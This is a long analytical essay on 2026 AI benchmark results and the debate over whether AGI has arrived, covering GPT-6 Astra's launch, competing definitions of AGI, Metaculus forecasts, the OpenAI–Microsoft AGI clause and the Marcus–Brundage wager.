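| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent-flaws version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

By 5 September the last figure was back to 5.5% and Fable 5.1's mathematics score was back to 87.8%.

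The changes were mixed, though TNW thought they mostly favoured Astra. The edits to the hallucination and mathematics results made Astra's lead look bigger, but doubling Sol's ExploitBench score made that lead look smaller. OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said the edits were fixes to give the best estimate of available performance. This explanation is plausible for a coding score that moved from 57.7% to 57.9%, but less so for a rival's mathematics score that fell by almost ten points and then recovered. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to maximise a score. Vincent Sunn Chen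 of the AI company Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes, but wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revise a score.

The ARC figure also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published post. ARC Prize's table lists these scores for maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI had probably just switched to the best of the six settings. In the post, OpenAI described its scores as "the maximum at any effort". The difference hardly matters here, since all six adapter runs scored above 96%.

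### Replacing a test after a pass

ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for November 2026, with two models from July for comparison:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |

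The list doesn't include the harness used, so part of the jump since July may come from the harness. The leading models have saturated all three versions, though the third still separates them from weaker models such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which scored 0.42%.

ARC Prize welcomed Astra's result as a major milestone but declined to join those declaring that AGI had arrived. It wrote that it had made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and that it was already considering what the next benchmark should test. It had responded the same way after o3, so a reader might reasonably ask whether any score would satisfy the organization.

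The dates support ARC's developers. Chollet listed the first version's weaknesses in 2019. Work on the second version was under way two years before o3's result, and work on the third had begun by the time they announced that result. The ARC-AGI-3 report, from the spring of 2026, calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions. The developers had also said before both o3's result and Astra's that a pass would not prove AGI, so they did not invent that objection afterwards.

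Their publicity was less careful. They put "AGI" in the benchmark's name, and when they released the human data for the third version, they wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Readers who are told that low scores show the absence of AGI will naturally take high scores as evidence of its presence. Chollet had also suggested in 2019 that a human-level solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. That suggestion should have been assessed once such solvers existed, but the posts on o3 and Astra don't return to it.

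The criterion from December 2024 is now the most important standard, but it is hard to apply. It doesn't specify who has to fail to create a task that is easy for people and hard for AI, or how long they have to try. The recent tasks also weren't especially easy for people, who succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts at the public games. For the next generation of benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and *recursive self-improvement*, AI's ability to build better AI. Most regular people can't do either, so an AI that failed such a test could still be AGI by ARC Prize's own criterion.

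## Declarations that AGI has arrived, 2023–2026

From 2023 onward, people announced that AGI had arrived, citing systems much weaker than Astra. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive also said that AGI had arrived, and neither defined the term. ARC Prize wrote in September 2026 that Astra's scores did not prove it. The people who made these announcements can't all be right about the date unless they meant different things by AGI.

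### What the definitions require

The term "artificial general intelligence" began as a contrast with "narrow" AI, programs that each do one thing, such as filtering spam. Mark Gubrud, a graduate student, used it in a little-noticed 1997 paper. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase and suggested it to the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Goertzel wanted a name for systems that could solve many kinds of problems, including kinds unknown when the systems were built. Some early definitions required much more. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, quotes one by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin that requires a program to have its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", although nobody has a test for whether a program worries.

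Later definitions compared AI with people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at "most economically valuable work". To check this, someone would have to decide which work is valuable and then test AI against workers at most of it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a practical version proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes for a job if it does the work without revealing that it is an AI and the employer hires it. Once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, exists.

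People also misquote the charter. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives its standard as performing *all* economically valuable work *as well as or better than* humans. "All" makes the definition much stricter, while "as well as" makes it slightly easier to meet. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans this means, what the AI has to be smarter at, and which tools it may use.

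Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) grades systems by how many tasks they can do and how well. A "competent AGI" must match the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as planning and judging one's own work. An "expert AGI" must reach the 90th percentile. Fletcher and Khan point out that the paper doesn't settle which tasks count. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update to *Levels of AGI* placed current systems below "competent", at "emerging AGI". Because even that level has "AGI" in its name, enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite the paper accurately.

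The easiest definition to check comes from a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and colleagues, which counts a system as AGI if it is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. They scored AI on ten mental abilities from a well-established psychological model of human intelligence, with 100% as the human level. GPT-5 got 57%. It was close to people on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far behind on speed, memory, vision and hearing. Todd doubts that even 100% would be enough, because some abilities are hard to test. He raised this objection before any system had come close, so he can fairly repeat it if one reaches 100%.

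In March 2026 Legg and other DeepMind researchers published another framework, also with ten abilities. It compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. This group is less skilled than the one in DeepMind's 2023 paper, but a system now has to match the group's median on all ten abilities, so it can fail because of a single weakness.

| Definition | Whom AI has to match or beat | At what | What is missing for a check |
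|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | people, unspecified | most economically valuable work | a list of the work, and trials against workers |
| *Levels of AGI* (2023), "competent" | the median skilled adult | a wide range of non-physical tasks | an agreed list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | a well-educated adult | ten mental abilities | little, as the tests give a score |
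| DeepMind's framework (2026) | the median adult with a secondary education | ten mental abilities, with no exceptions | good tests for five of the ten, as of March 2026 |

### Early declarations

In March 2023 Microsoft researchers wrote in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper, that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but "still incomplete" form of AGI. An incomplete AGI is not yet AGI, so the paper claimed less than its title suggests. Critics still accused Microsoft of hype. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited".

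Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared that year that AGI had arrived. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that they based this claim on language models' ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Their standard required models to handle a wide range of tasks, but not to do them as well as people.

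Elon Musk had a legal reason to call existing models AGI, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft excluded AGI at the time. His 2024 court filings against OpenAI alleged that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI.

Early in 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in a Nature comment that AI already had human-level intelligence, citing its success at the Turing test as evidence.

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had "said a billion" and hadn't said "forever", so the company could later lose its value and still meet the standard. Later in the interview, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent.

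Fridman's definition is narrow, but a single example would be enough to show that it had been met. Kahn's account of the interview mentions no company that meets it. Many people who repeated Huang's statement left out the question he was answering, and without it "we've achieved AGI" sounds like a claim about human intelligence in general.

新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reports that Huang told investors on 26 August 2026 that AGI had been achieved for many tasks. With that qualification the claim means very little, because the "G" stands for "general", and a chess program has superhuman ability for one task. Huang also cited a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 by an Nvidia agent. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a memory that persisted through long sessions and a supervisor program that intervened whenever the model got stuck repeating itself. The score was for the public games,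 and within hours of Nvidia's announcement Chollet objected that 100% on those is not 100% on the benchmark.

### Did OpenAI declare AGI?

On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, introduced GPT-6 Astra to reporters. He said that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left the question "up to the reader to decide". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

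Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman similarly retreated after telling Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

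Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said that he and his colleagues had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but that it hadn't happened like that.

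OpenAI did not declare AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, gave a personal opinion and declined to present it as the company's position. The opening of OpenAI's announcement calls Astra the most intelligent model in the world and lists its scores, but doesn't call it AGI. However, Axios' headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), attributes Brockman's words to the company, although the article describes them as what he "personally believes". Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* also states that "OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra marks the arrival of AGI".

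The journalists got this wrong, but Brockman made the mistake easy to make. He was speaking for OpenAI at its product launch, and he closed the press briefing with a slogan he must have wanted reporters to quote. OpenAI got the publicity of declaring AGI without having to defend a definition of it.

On 6 September, Huang posted "AGI has arrived", referring to Astra. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes this reply.

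### The case for arrival

A better argument for arrival than either executive gave starts from the original purpose of the word "general". Agüera y Arcas says that breadth is separate from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks language made them general, because predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of its subject, and a user can then ask for almost anything. If AGI means the opposite of narrow AI, as it did in the early 2000s, it has existed for years. Even Toner, who wants to retire the term, accepts that the original ChatGPT was general in a way that no earlier AI had been.

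Oriol Vinyals, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has said that today's models would have met the definitions of AGI used seven years ago. An AI researcher in 2019 who saw Astra without knowing how it works would very likely have called it AGI, because it converses on any subject, writes software, operates a computer and works out the rules of unfamiliar games. People who refuse to call it AGI now may just have got used to it.

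A third argument is that critics hold AI to a standard that no person meets. Nobody is good at everything, and people rely on notebooks, calculators and colleagues. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, sees no obvious reason why an AI should have to give up its tools to qualify as AGI, though he concludes that Astra is only "proto-AGI".

Vinyals's argument works well for what people expected AGI to look like but less well for their written definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Todd wrote in early 2026 that AI clearly didn't meet this standard, because meeting it would mean preferring an AI to a human for almost any job. In September, Bauschard found no public evidence that Astra had changed this. The imagined 2019 researcher might also have withdrawn the verdict after using Astra for a month and finding out what it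 couldn't do. That revision would be fair if the researcher had assumed that any such system must have the missing abilities.

In August 2025, a year before Astra, the research firm Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Astra wrote its own program libraries during ARC-AGI-3 games, which Forrester counts as tool-building. It also learned within a session but retained nothing afterwards. Forrester concluded that AGI was here but "just barely competent".

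Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria early, but they were lenient. To reach the first of its four stages, a system must carry out linked tasks over days, notice what it doesn't know and refine its actions through memory and self-criticism, but it may do all this "within a specific domain under close supervision". An AI confined to one domain is not general in the original sense, and readers who see "AGI has arrived" in the headline will expect more. Forrester also calls the arrival "a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible", although its own forecast for the first stage was 2026 to 2030.

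### The case against

Marcus, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi answered the Nature comment in February 2026, in an essay that New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) quotes at length. They argue that the people declaring AGI have changed its definition, which originally required a system to work robustly in different environments, cope reliably with novelty and pursue goals on its own. Benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, so a high score may show only that a system recognises familiar patterns.

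Early definitions of AGI mostly support the view that critics didn't add new requirements after language models appeared. Goertzel's definitions already included autonomy and the ability to solve new kinds of problems. A reliability requirement is harder to find, because the early definitions that Kahn and Toner quote don't say how often a system may fail, and people fail often too.

Later events have weakened their evidence, though. They dismissed AI's proofs of Erdős problems as quick recombination of known techniques and added that some of the problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Todd's reasons for "not yet" are also weaker now. He listed simple web navigation among the things that AI did worse than almost all humans, but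 by September OpenAI was promoting Astra mainly for its use of computers. Neither change shows that AGI has arrived. But critics who argue from current failures have to keep finding new ones, and will seem to be raising the standard for AGI even if their definition of it has not changed.

Other critics used standards that Brockman hadn't claimed to meet. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and that he'd eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Requiring "all" capabilities is much stricter than the charter's "most", but it isn't new. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a similar standard. Walsh's prediction about the eight-year-old is useful because anyone can test it.

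Goertzel, a pioneer of the term AGI, has been using Astra himself. He told Musser that it only does things he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He presumably meant just the tasks he had given it, since a system that could do everything a leading AI researcher can do, only faster, would be AGI by every definition in the table. The definition in his own book doesn't include creativity, unless that falls under solving new problems.

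Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much text the models need. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person after reading far less. This resembles Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning. It also means that no score could persuade Bach if the system had to read most of the internet to get it.

Marcus helped write the 2025 definition, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his wager with Miles Brundage. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts. The wager is older than the definition, however, so Marcus was returning to an earlier standard. A fairer criticism is that he has two standards and chose the harder one.

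### A proof by another model

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) appeared on 10 September. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra's results against a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, Nils Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain.

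Astra's scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra had no results for many of the proposed tests. The entry for the imitation game reads "Prior GPT evidence" because only earlier models had played it.

That label helps prevent readers from crediting one system with another's work, as they might with the Navier–Stokes proof. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A more capable internal model at OpenAI found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it, which means writing it in a language that software can check step by step. OpenAI announced the proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, so a reader who saw both pieces of news would naturally assume that Astra had found it. For Astra,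 the proof is evidence only of an ability to formalise and check proofs. Astra's own contributions to mathematics include helping to improve a result about gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Brockman's "AGI era" is a claim about a period, and a proof by any OpenAI model supports it. Huang's claim was about Astra, so the proof gives it little support. The proof also doesn't show that the internal model was AGI, since the AGI Society had no results for that model on anything else. OpenAI might have one system that proves great theorems and another that fills in tax forms, but "general" originally meant that a single system should do both.

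Altman had raised such expectations himself. Axios (2026) quotes him telling customers at a preview that Astra would be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

### Why the argument got worse as AI got better

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that a vague target becomes more disputed as people get nearer to it. Suppose a group is driving from London to "the North" of England. In London, the passengers all agree that they haven't arrived and should keep going, so it doesn't matter that each would draw the border in a different place. Around Derbyshire they start to argue, although none of them has changed their mind, because the car has reached the area where their borders differ. The argument will stop by the time they get to Newcastle.

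Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term gave a useful direction when AI was far from all of them, but today's systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. She adds that AI improves at very different speeds at different tasks, so a system can pass a demanding standard in mathematics while failing an easy one for remembering what happened last week. This lengthens the period in which people can honestly disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

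If Irving is right, we should expect more dispute over whether AGI has arrived as AI gets close to it, even if every speaker has kept the same private definition since 2005. The growing dispute is therefore not a sign that anyone is cheating. It is also mild evidence against the view that AGI is still far away, because people would then have less to argue about. But particular speakers may still have changed their definitions, since vagueness is equally convenient for people who want AGI to have arrived and people who don't. We can tell whether a given speaker has done so only by checking a definition written down earlier.

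### Facts, words and consequences

Agüera y Arcas and Bach would still disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if both knew everything the system can do, because one cares about breadth and the other about efficient learning. Forrester and Marcus would still disagree too. None of them questions Astra's scores, so their dispute is about what "AGI" means.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and more evidence would help. Two such questions are whether Astra can do most paid work better than the people who do it now, and whether it fails at any simple task that an eight-year-old can do. Both have answers whether or not anyone uses the word AGI. Toner recommends naming the specific development that matters, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

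People probably still argue over the term AGI because the label has consequences. Musk wanted a court to apply it. Fletcher and Khan suggest that when a contract depends on whether AGI has been reached, the parties can benefit from delaying the declaration or keeping it ambiguous, even if the technology hasn't changed. Altman has lately called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but in August he still gave the end of 2026 as the date for its arrival.

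Todd worries that if people hear AGI is already here and see life go on as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and ignore warnings about systems that really could do almost everything a person can. This worry, which he is open about, gives him a reason unrelated to current AI's abilities to prefer a strict definition, just as Huang has a reason to prefer a loose one because he sells the chips. Siegler expects the declaration to feed a backlash, since Astra's launch changed nothing overnight and his computer still can't arrange to get his mother home from the airport.

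OpenAI's charter makes work the standard for AGI, so evidence about work would have been the most useful. OpenAI has built benchmarks of economically valuable tasks, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that one of them was missing from the launch.

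## Milestones fixed in advance by a question, a contract or a wager, 2018–2026

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang could announce AGI in September 2026 without defining it because nobody had the authority to overrule them. A few months earlier, Brockman would have had to be more careful, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had long attached legal consequences to the word AGI. From October 2025, a panel of experts was also supposed to check any declaration OpenAI made. The contract was one of three attempts to settle in advance what would count as general AI and who would decide, along with a Metaculus forecasting question and Gary Marcus's wager with Miles Brundage.

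### "Weakly general" AI

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus's forecasters when somebody would build, test and publicly announce a single system that could do four things:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. This is a set of sentences such as "The cup wouldn't go in the box because it was too wide", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to.
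3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In 2016 that took a score of 600 out of 800. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

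The system also has to be unified. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or describe its progress and name the objects on the screen while it plays. This rules out four specialised programs joined together, but still allows an engineer to fine-tune one language model on exactly these four tasks, even if that makes the model worse at everything else.

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd sentences to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. These are different systems, and GPT-3 couldn't have read an image of an exam page. Combining results from different systems matters little for the sentences and the SAT, because any leading model of 2026 could surely do both.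 *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* likewise calls all the criteria except the game "long since saturated".

The SAT criterion, read literally, may still exclude every leading model, because developers train their models on much of the internet and can hardly promise that the data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. But the rule was presumably meant to exclude memorised answers, and a model that can solve new Olympiad problems doesn't need memorised answers to do well on the SAT.

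Montezuma's Revenge is harder to grade because researchers mostly haven't measured what the criterion requires. In the game's first level, the player collects keys and avoids traps in a pyramid of 24 rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that finishing the level requires collecting three of the four keys and visiting at least 15 rooms. A program could therefore finish the level but fail the criterion because it missed nine rooms.

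*TopoExplore* (2026) does report room counts. Its exploration program reached all 24 rooms in 60% of runs, compared with 62% for an established method called Go-Explore. Successful runs took a median of 43 million frames for its program and 42 million for Go-Explore. At 60 frames a second, the 100-hour limit is 21.6 million frames, so a typical successful run needed almost twice that many. The programs also cannot take an exam or hold a conversation.

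General-purpose models learn some similar games very quickly. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a dungeon in which players must remember rooms, keys, hazards and treasures from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the company's Claude Code software, got full marks in every trial, on average by its second or third attempt, while the best human player did so on the fifth. A leading model could quite possibly explore Montezuma's pyramid within 100 hours too. However, the question requires somebody to test this and announce it, and a laboratory whose models prove famous theorems has little to gain from publicising its score on a 1984 game.

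### Citing a prize that no longer runs

The Loebner contest was last held in 2019, a few months before Anthony's question opened. That question could still be resolved because it asks for a test "of the type" that would win silver. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked for the date of an actual award, which no AI could win once the contest had ended. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus eventually resolved the question as ambiguous.

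Even for the question that survived, the test had to be reconstructed, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* did so from archived web pages. In the 2018 final, four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges. The post points out that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance.

If judges are only guessing, a program has a 69% chance of fooling at least two of four. To do so 90% of the time, it would need about a 68% chance of fooling each judge, so judges would have to choose it over the human well over half the time. "Reliably" therefore requires either a superhuman imitation or many contests. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games, and GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games. If they did equally well against Loebner judges, GPT-4.5 would fool at least two of four 94% of the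 time, and GPT-5 81% of the time.

Metaculus's administrators had ruled out that assumption. Judges in past Loebner contests had asked Winograd-type questions, so the administrators interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen's student and online participants don't fit that description, and the judges in the Finnish experiment asked very few questions. Under the administrators' reading, Mollick should count two criteria as met and one as plausible but unproven, with the game as the fourth.

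Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) avoids the problem by describing the test's features instead of naming a contest. In October 2025 its forecasters expected a pass in May 2029, 19 months after their date for weakly general AI, so they evidently thought the silver test would be easier. They also gave an 85% chance that an AI would complete the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030.

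### Do forecasters predict the criteria or the title?

A person who sees "weakly general AI" in a headline probably won't think of Atari, though one of the four tests in the Metaculus question on it involves an Atari game. Forecasters may not have the tests in mind either. In October 2025 Metaculus displayed five factors that users had suggested might move the forecast, and none mentioned any of the tests. The factors included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and a joke about an AI enrolling at art school in Vienna.

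Some forecasters do read the resolution criteria. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a prediction market named after the Metaculus question, one trader bet against it because of that question's Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements. But the market's own rule was that "industry experts" had to agree that weak AGI had arrived. Another trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. People in the same market were therefore betting on at least two different events.

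When the Manifold market opened, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025, but the question had not resolved by that date. In July 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was 2 May 2027, and by October it was 17 October 2027. In the second half of 2026 it was 3 September 2027, and the question was still open.

Metaculus also has a question about the first "general" AI system, as opposed to "weakly general". Longterm Wiki lists its tougher criteria, which include a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, and general robotic abilities. Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date forward by more than two and a half years, from June 2033 to November 2030. Over the same period, the date for weakly general AI moved by about six weeks.

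If forecasters were responding only to the questions' titles, rapid progress should have made both forecast dates earlier. The weaker question's date could not move up as much, since its median started only two years away. Still, many of its forecasters seem to have noticed that the remaining obstacles were an old video game, a defunct contest and the lack of anyone with a reason to run the tests.

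Even stricter criteria leave room for dispute over whether a system is AGI. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether the system that satisfies the tougher Metaculus question will deserve to be called AGI. Traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%. The market's creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new abilities, might still satisfy them. The creator will resolve the market according to whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI.

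### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows this condition through the companies' public statements.

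| Terms | Who decided | What counted as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | the charter's definition, as far as the public knew |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | OpenAI's board | systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declared, an expert panel verified | a contractual definition that the announcement didn't give |
| April 2026 | nobody | apparently nothing, because dates replaced AGI |

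The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter is far too vague to decide who owns what. It was also strange for Microsoft to sign a contract that let OpenAI declare AGI, since OpenAI would gain from the declaration. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* says that Microsoft could have lost access to the technology as soon as OpenAI made it.

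The $100 billion threshold came from the caps OpenAI had placed on its earliest investors' profits, which totaled about that amount. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its investors everything it owed them. That is a sensible condition for a lender to want, but a very odd definition of AGI, because a company might earn $100 billion from a narrow product, and a laboratory that gave away a true AGI would earn nothing.

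The profit threshold was also less definite than it looked. The Information, which reported it, described systems with the *ability* to generate the profits. A system could have that ability before earning any money, so someone would still have had to judge a forecast of its profits.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced the next version of its agreement with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service also lasted "until" AGI. But its licence for models and products would now run through 2032 even if AGI arrived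 sooner, so Microsoft could no longer lose all its rights at once.

The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end its payments just by declaring AGI. But the panel would act only if OpenAI declared AGI first, and the announcement of the panel didn't say who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition and the process were "unchanged", again without publishing the definition.

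On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows the company for business customers, both concluded that the clause was no longer in force. The contract is private, so this is an inference from the new wording, but it's hard to see what else the wording could mean. Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract supports the same conclusion.

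The end of 2030 is a better contract term than AGI was, because everyone can agree when it arrives. Using a date also meant that the panel never had to rule on whether AGI had been reached. Astra came out about four months later. If the October terms had still applied when Brockman called AGI a "spiritual concept", his listeners would have asked whether OpenAI was about to stop paying Microsoft.

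### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed to a bet on ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

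A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, will decide the wager between Marcus and Brundage. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. Marcus and Brundage tell them to consider what is technically feasible with modest resources, defined as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. An AI can therefore get credit for a task that nobody has given it. Under the Metaculus question, by contrast, an ability doesn't count until somebody has tested and announced it.

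No judges have ruled yet, so the right-hand column below is only an estimate of how things stand in December 2026.

| Task | Likely state |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Probably within reach, though "know when to laugh" is hard to mark |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel, including what it implies | Probably within reach |
| 3. Write obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | Close, but one invented fact could fail a piece |
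| 4. Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve its puzzles | Strong on simple games, less certain for "almost any" |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably within reach, since software can look up every case |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length is no obstacle, but "bug-free" is |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Little evidence |
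| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Little evidence |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Depends on whether mathematics counts |
| 10. Convert published proofs into a form that software can check | Very strong, but the judges' trial is strict |

The evidence on games is better than it was when the two men made the bet. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of them. But ARC's games are small coloured grids, and a fast three-dimensional game requires very different skills.

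Original long-form writing looks much weaker. *hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions, considers whether an AI can turn a one-paragraph prompt into a visual novel as good as the trashiest ones on sale, a standard far below that of a Pulitzer. The author thinks it probably can, given suitable software around the model.

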